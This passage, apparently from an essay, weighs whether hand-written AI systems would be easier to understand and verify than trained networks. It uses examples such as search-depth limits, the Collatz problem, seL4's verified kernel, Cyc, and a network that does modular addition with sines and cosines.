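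Another suggestion, from someone who defended legible designs in the discussion of Wentworth's post, was to limit how many steps ahead the program can plan. A programmer who understands a search knows what that limit means, but nobody can say the same about giving a neural network less computing time. The reply was that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan needs, and that it could need fewer than the plan the program's makers want. The invented chess position with the rook and the pawn supports this reply. One extra move of search reversed the program's choice there, and no one could have predicted that from the depth setting.

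Nor does the exact definition of checkmate in a chess program show that people could define cheating as exactly.

### Restricting how people build it

One commenter replied to Byrnes that, as a general rule of engineering, people who want a complex thing to be secure restrict how they build it, rather than building it in whatever way works and then trying to secure it. A programmer who writes in a suitable formal language with good habits can often prove things about the result fairly easily, but it is hard to prove even simple things about an unknown program downloaded from the internet. In this comparison, a trained network resembles the downloaded program.

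The commenter's example was the Collatz problem. A program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 7 this takes 16 steps, and starting from 27 it takes 111 and goes as high as 9,232. The program needs only a few lines, all of them clear, but no one has proved that it stops for every starting number.

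The solution is to avoid writing programs of that type. A programming language might allow a loop only if the programmer states beforehand how many times it can run. Every program in the language would then stop, without a separate proof for each one. The language couldn't express the Collatz program without a limit on its steps, but few people need that program.

This defence has the best support from real systems. The seL4 team had to change the design of its kernel to prove the kernel correct, and nobody could have added such a proof to an arbitrary program of the same length. C-Classic's automatic checks and the local corrections in ripple-down rules also relied on limits to what people could write.

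Such limits also narrow what a system can do. Lenat faced the same choice with Cyc and gave up the guarantees. He was strongly committed to hand-written knowledge and still decided against the restriction, which is a reason to doubt that it would be easy to keep in a general system.

Legg's results don't prove that an understandable general AI is impossible. They apply to predictors that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, and people might find a restricted way of building learners that gives up some of that generality and keeps enough to be useful. But no one has yet demonstrated a method that reliably produces capable, general programs that are easy to prove things about, so we can infer from the analogy with good software what such a method would offer, but not whether one exists.

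### A billion unlabelled numbers or a trillion

One critic raised a different objection to Wentworth's argument that labels make hand-written systems look more legible than they are. The critic's example was adding two numbers and finding the remainder after dividing by a third, which takes one short line of Python. When researchers worked out how a trained network did the same task, they found that it used sines and cosines. Even if someone rewrote that method in Python with good names, it would be harder to follow than the ordinary line.

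So two programs can do the same job and differ greatly in how hard they are to understand, whatever labels people use. The critic added that ordinary code consists of separate steps, which are easier to prove things about than large collections of numbers. Other software could also rewrite the code into clearer forms that do the same thing.

The other person in the exchange accepted the example but thought it unrepresentative, because the one-line program has no unlabelled parts and any program that deals with the real world will need many. They thought it fairer to compare a network that recognises images with 100 million weights to a Python program that does it with 5 million lines and a million meaningless variable names. The Python program would be somewhat less inscrutable, but not hugely so. The critic guessed that a program of a few hundred lines might recognise images, though less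 well than a network. The other person replied that a few hundred lines could not be enough, because people can easily recognise tens of thousands of kinds of objects.

At ten seconds a line, one person could read the 5 million lines in about seven working years, and a team of ten could do it in less than one. At the same rate, one person would need about 139 working years to read 100 million weights, and would learn almost nothing about images. The gap is therefore larger than the reply suggests, at least for a team prepared to spend a year. But reading a line with a meaningless variable doesn't tell anyone what the variable stands for, and the team would have to investigate a million such variables.

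Hand-built systems do seem easier to understand than trained ones, but the advantage shrinks as programs grow. Deep Blue's designers could probably explain nearly all of its numbers, but nobody at Cycorp could have read all of Cyc, even with names and definitions to help. If a hand-built AGI needed a billion unlabelled parts where a trained network needs a trillion, its makers would have a thousand times fewer parts to investigate, but still far too many to read.

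If a hand-built general AI had consisted of ten thousand parts, its builders might have understood it about as well as Deep Blue's engineers understood Deep Blue. Nobody knows how few such parts a general intelligence can have. The closest examples so far are human brains and very large trained networks, and no one chose either for being easy to understand.
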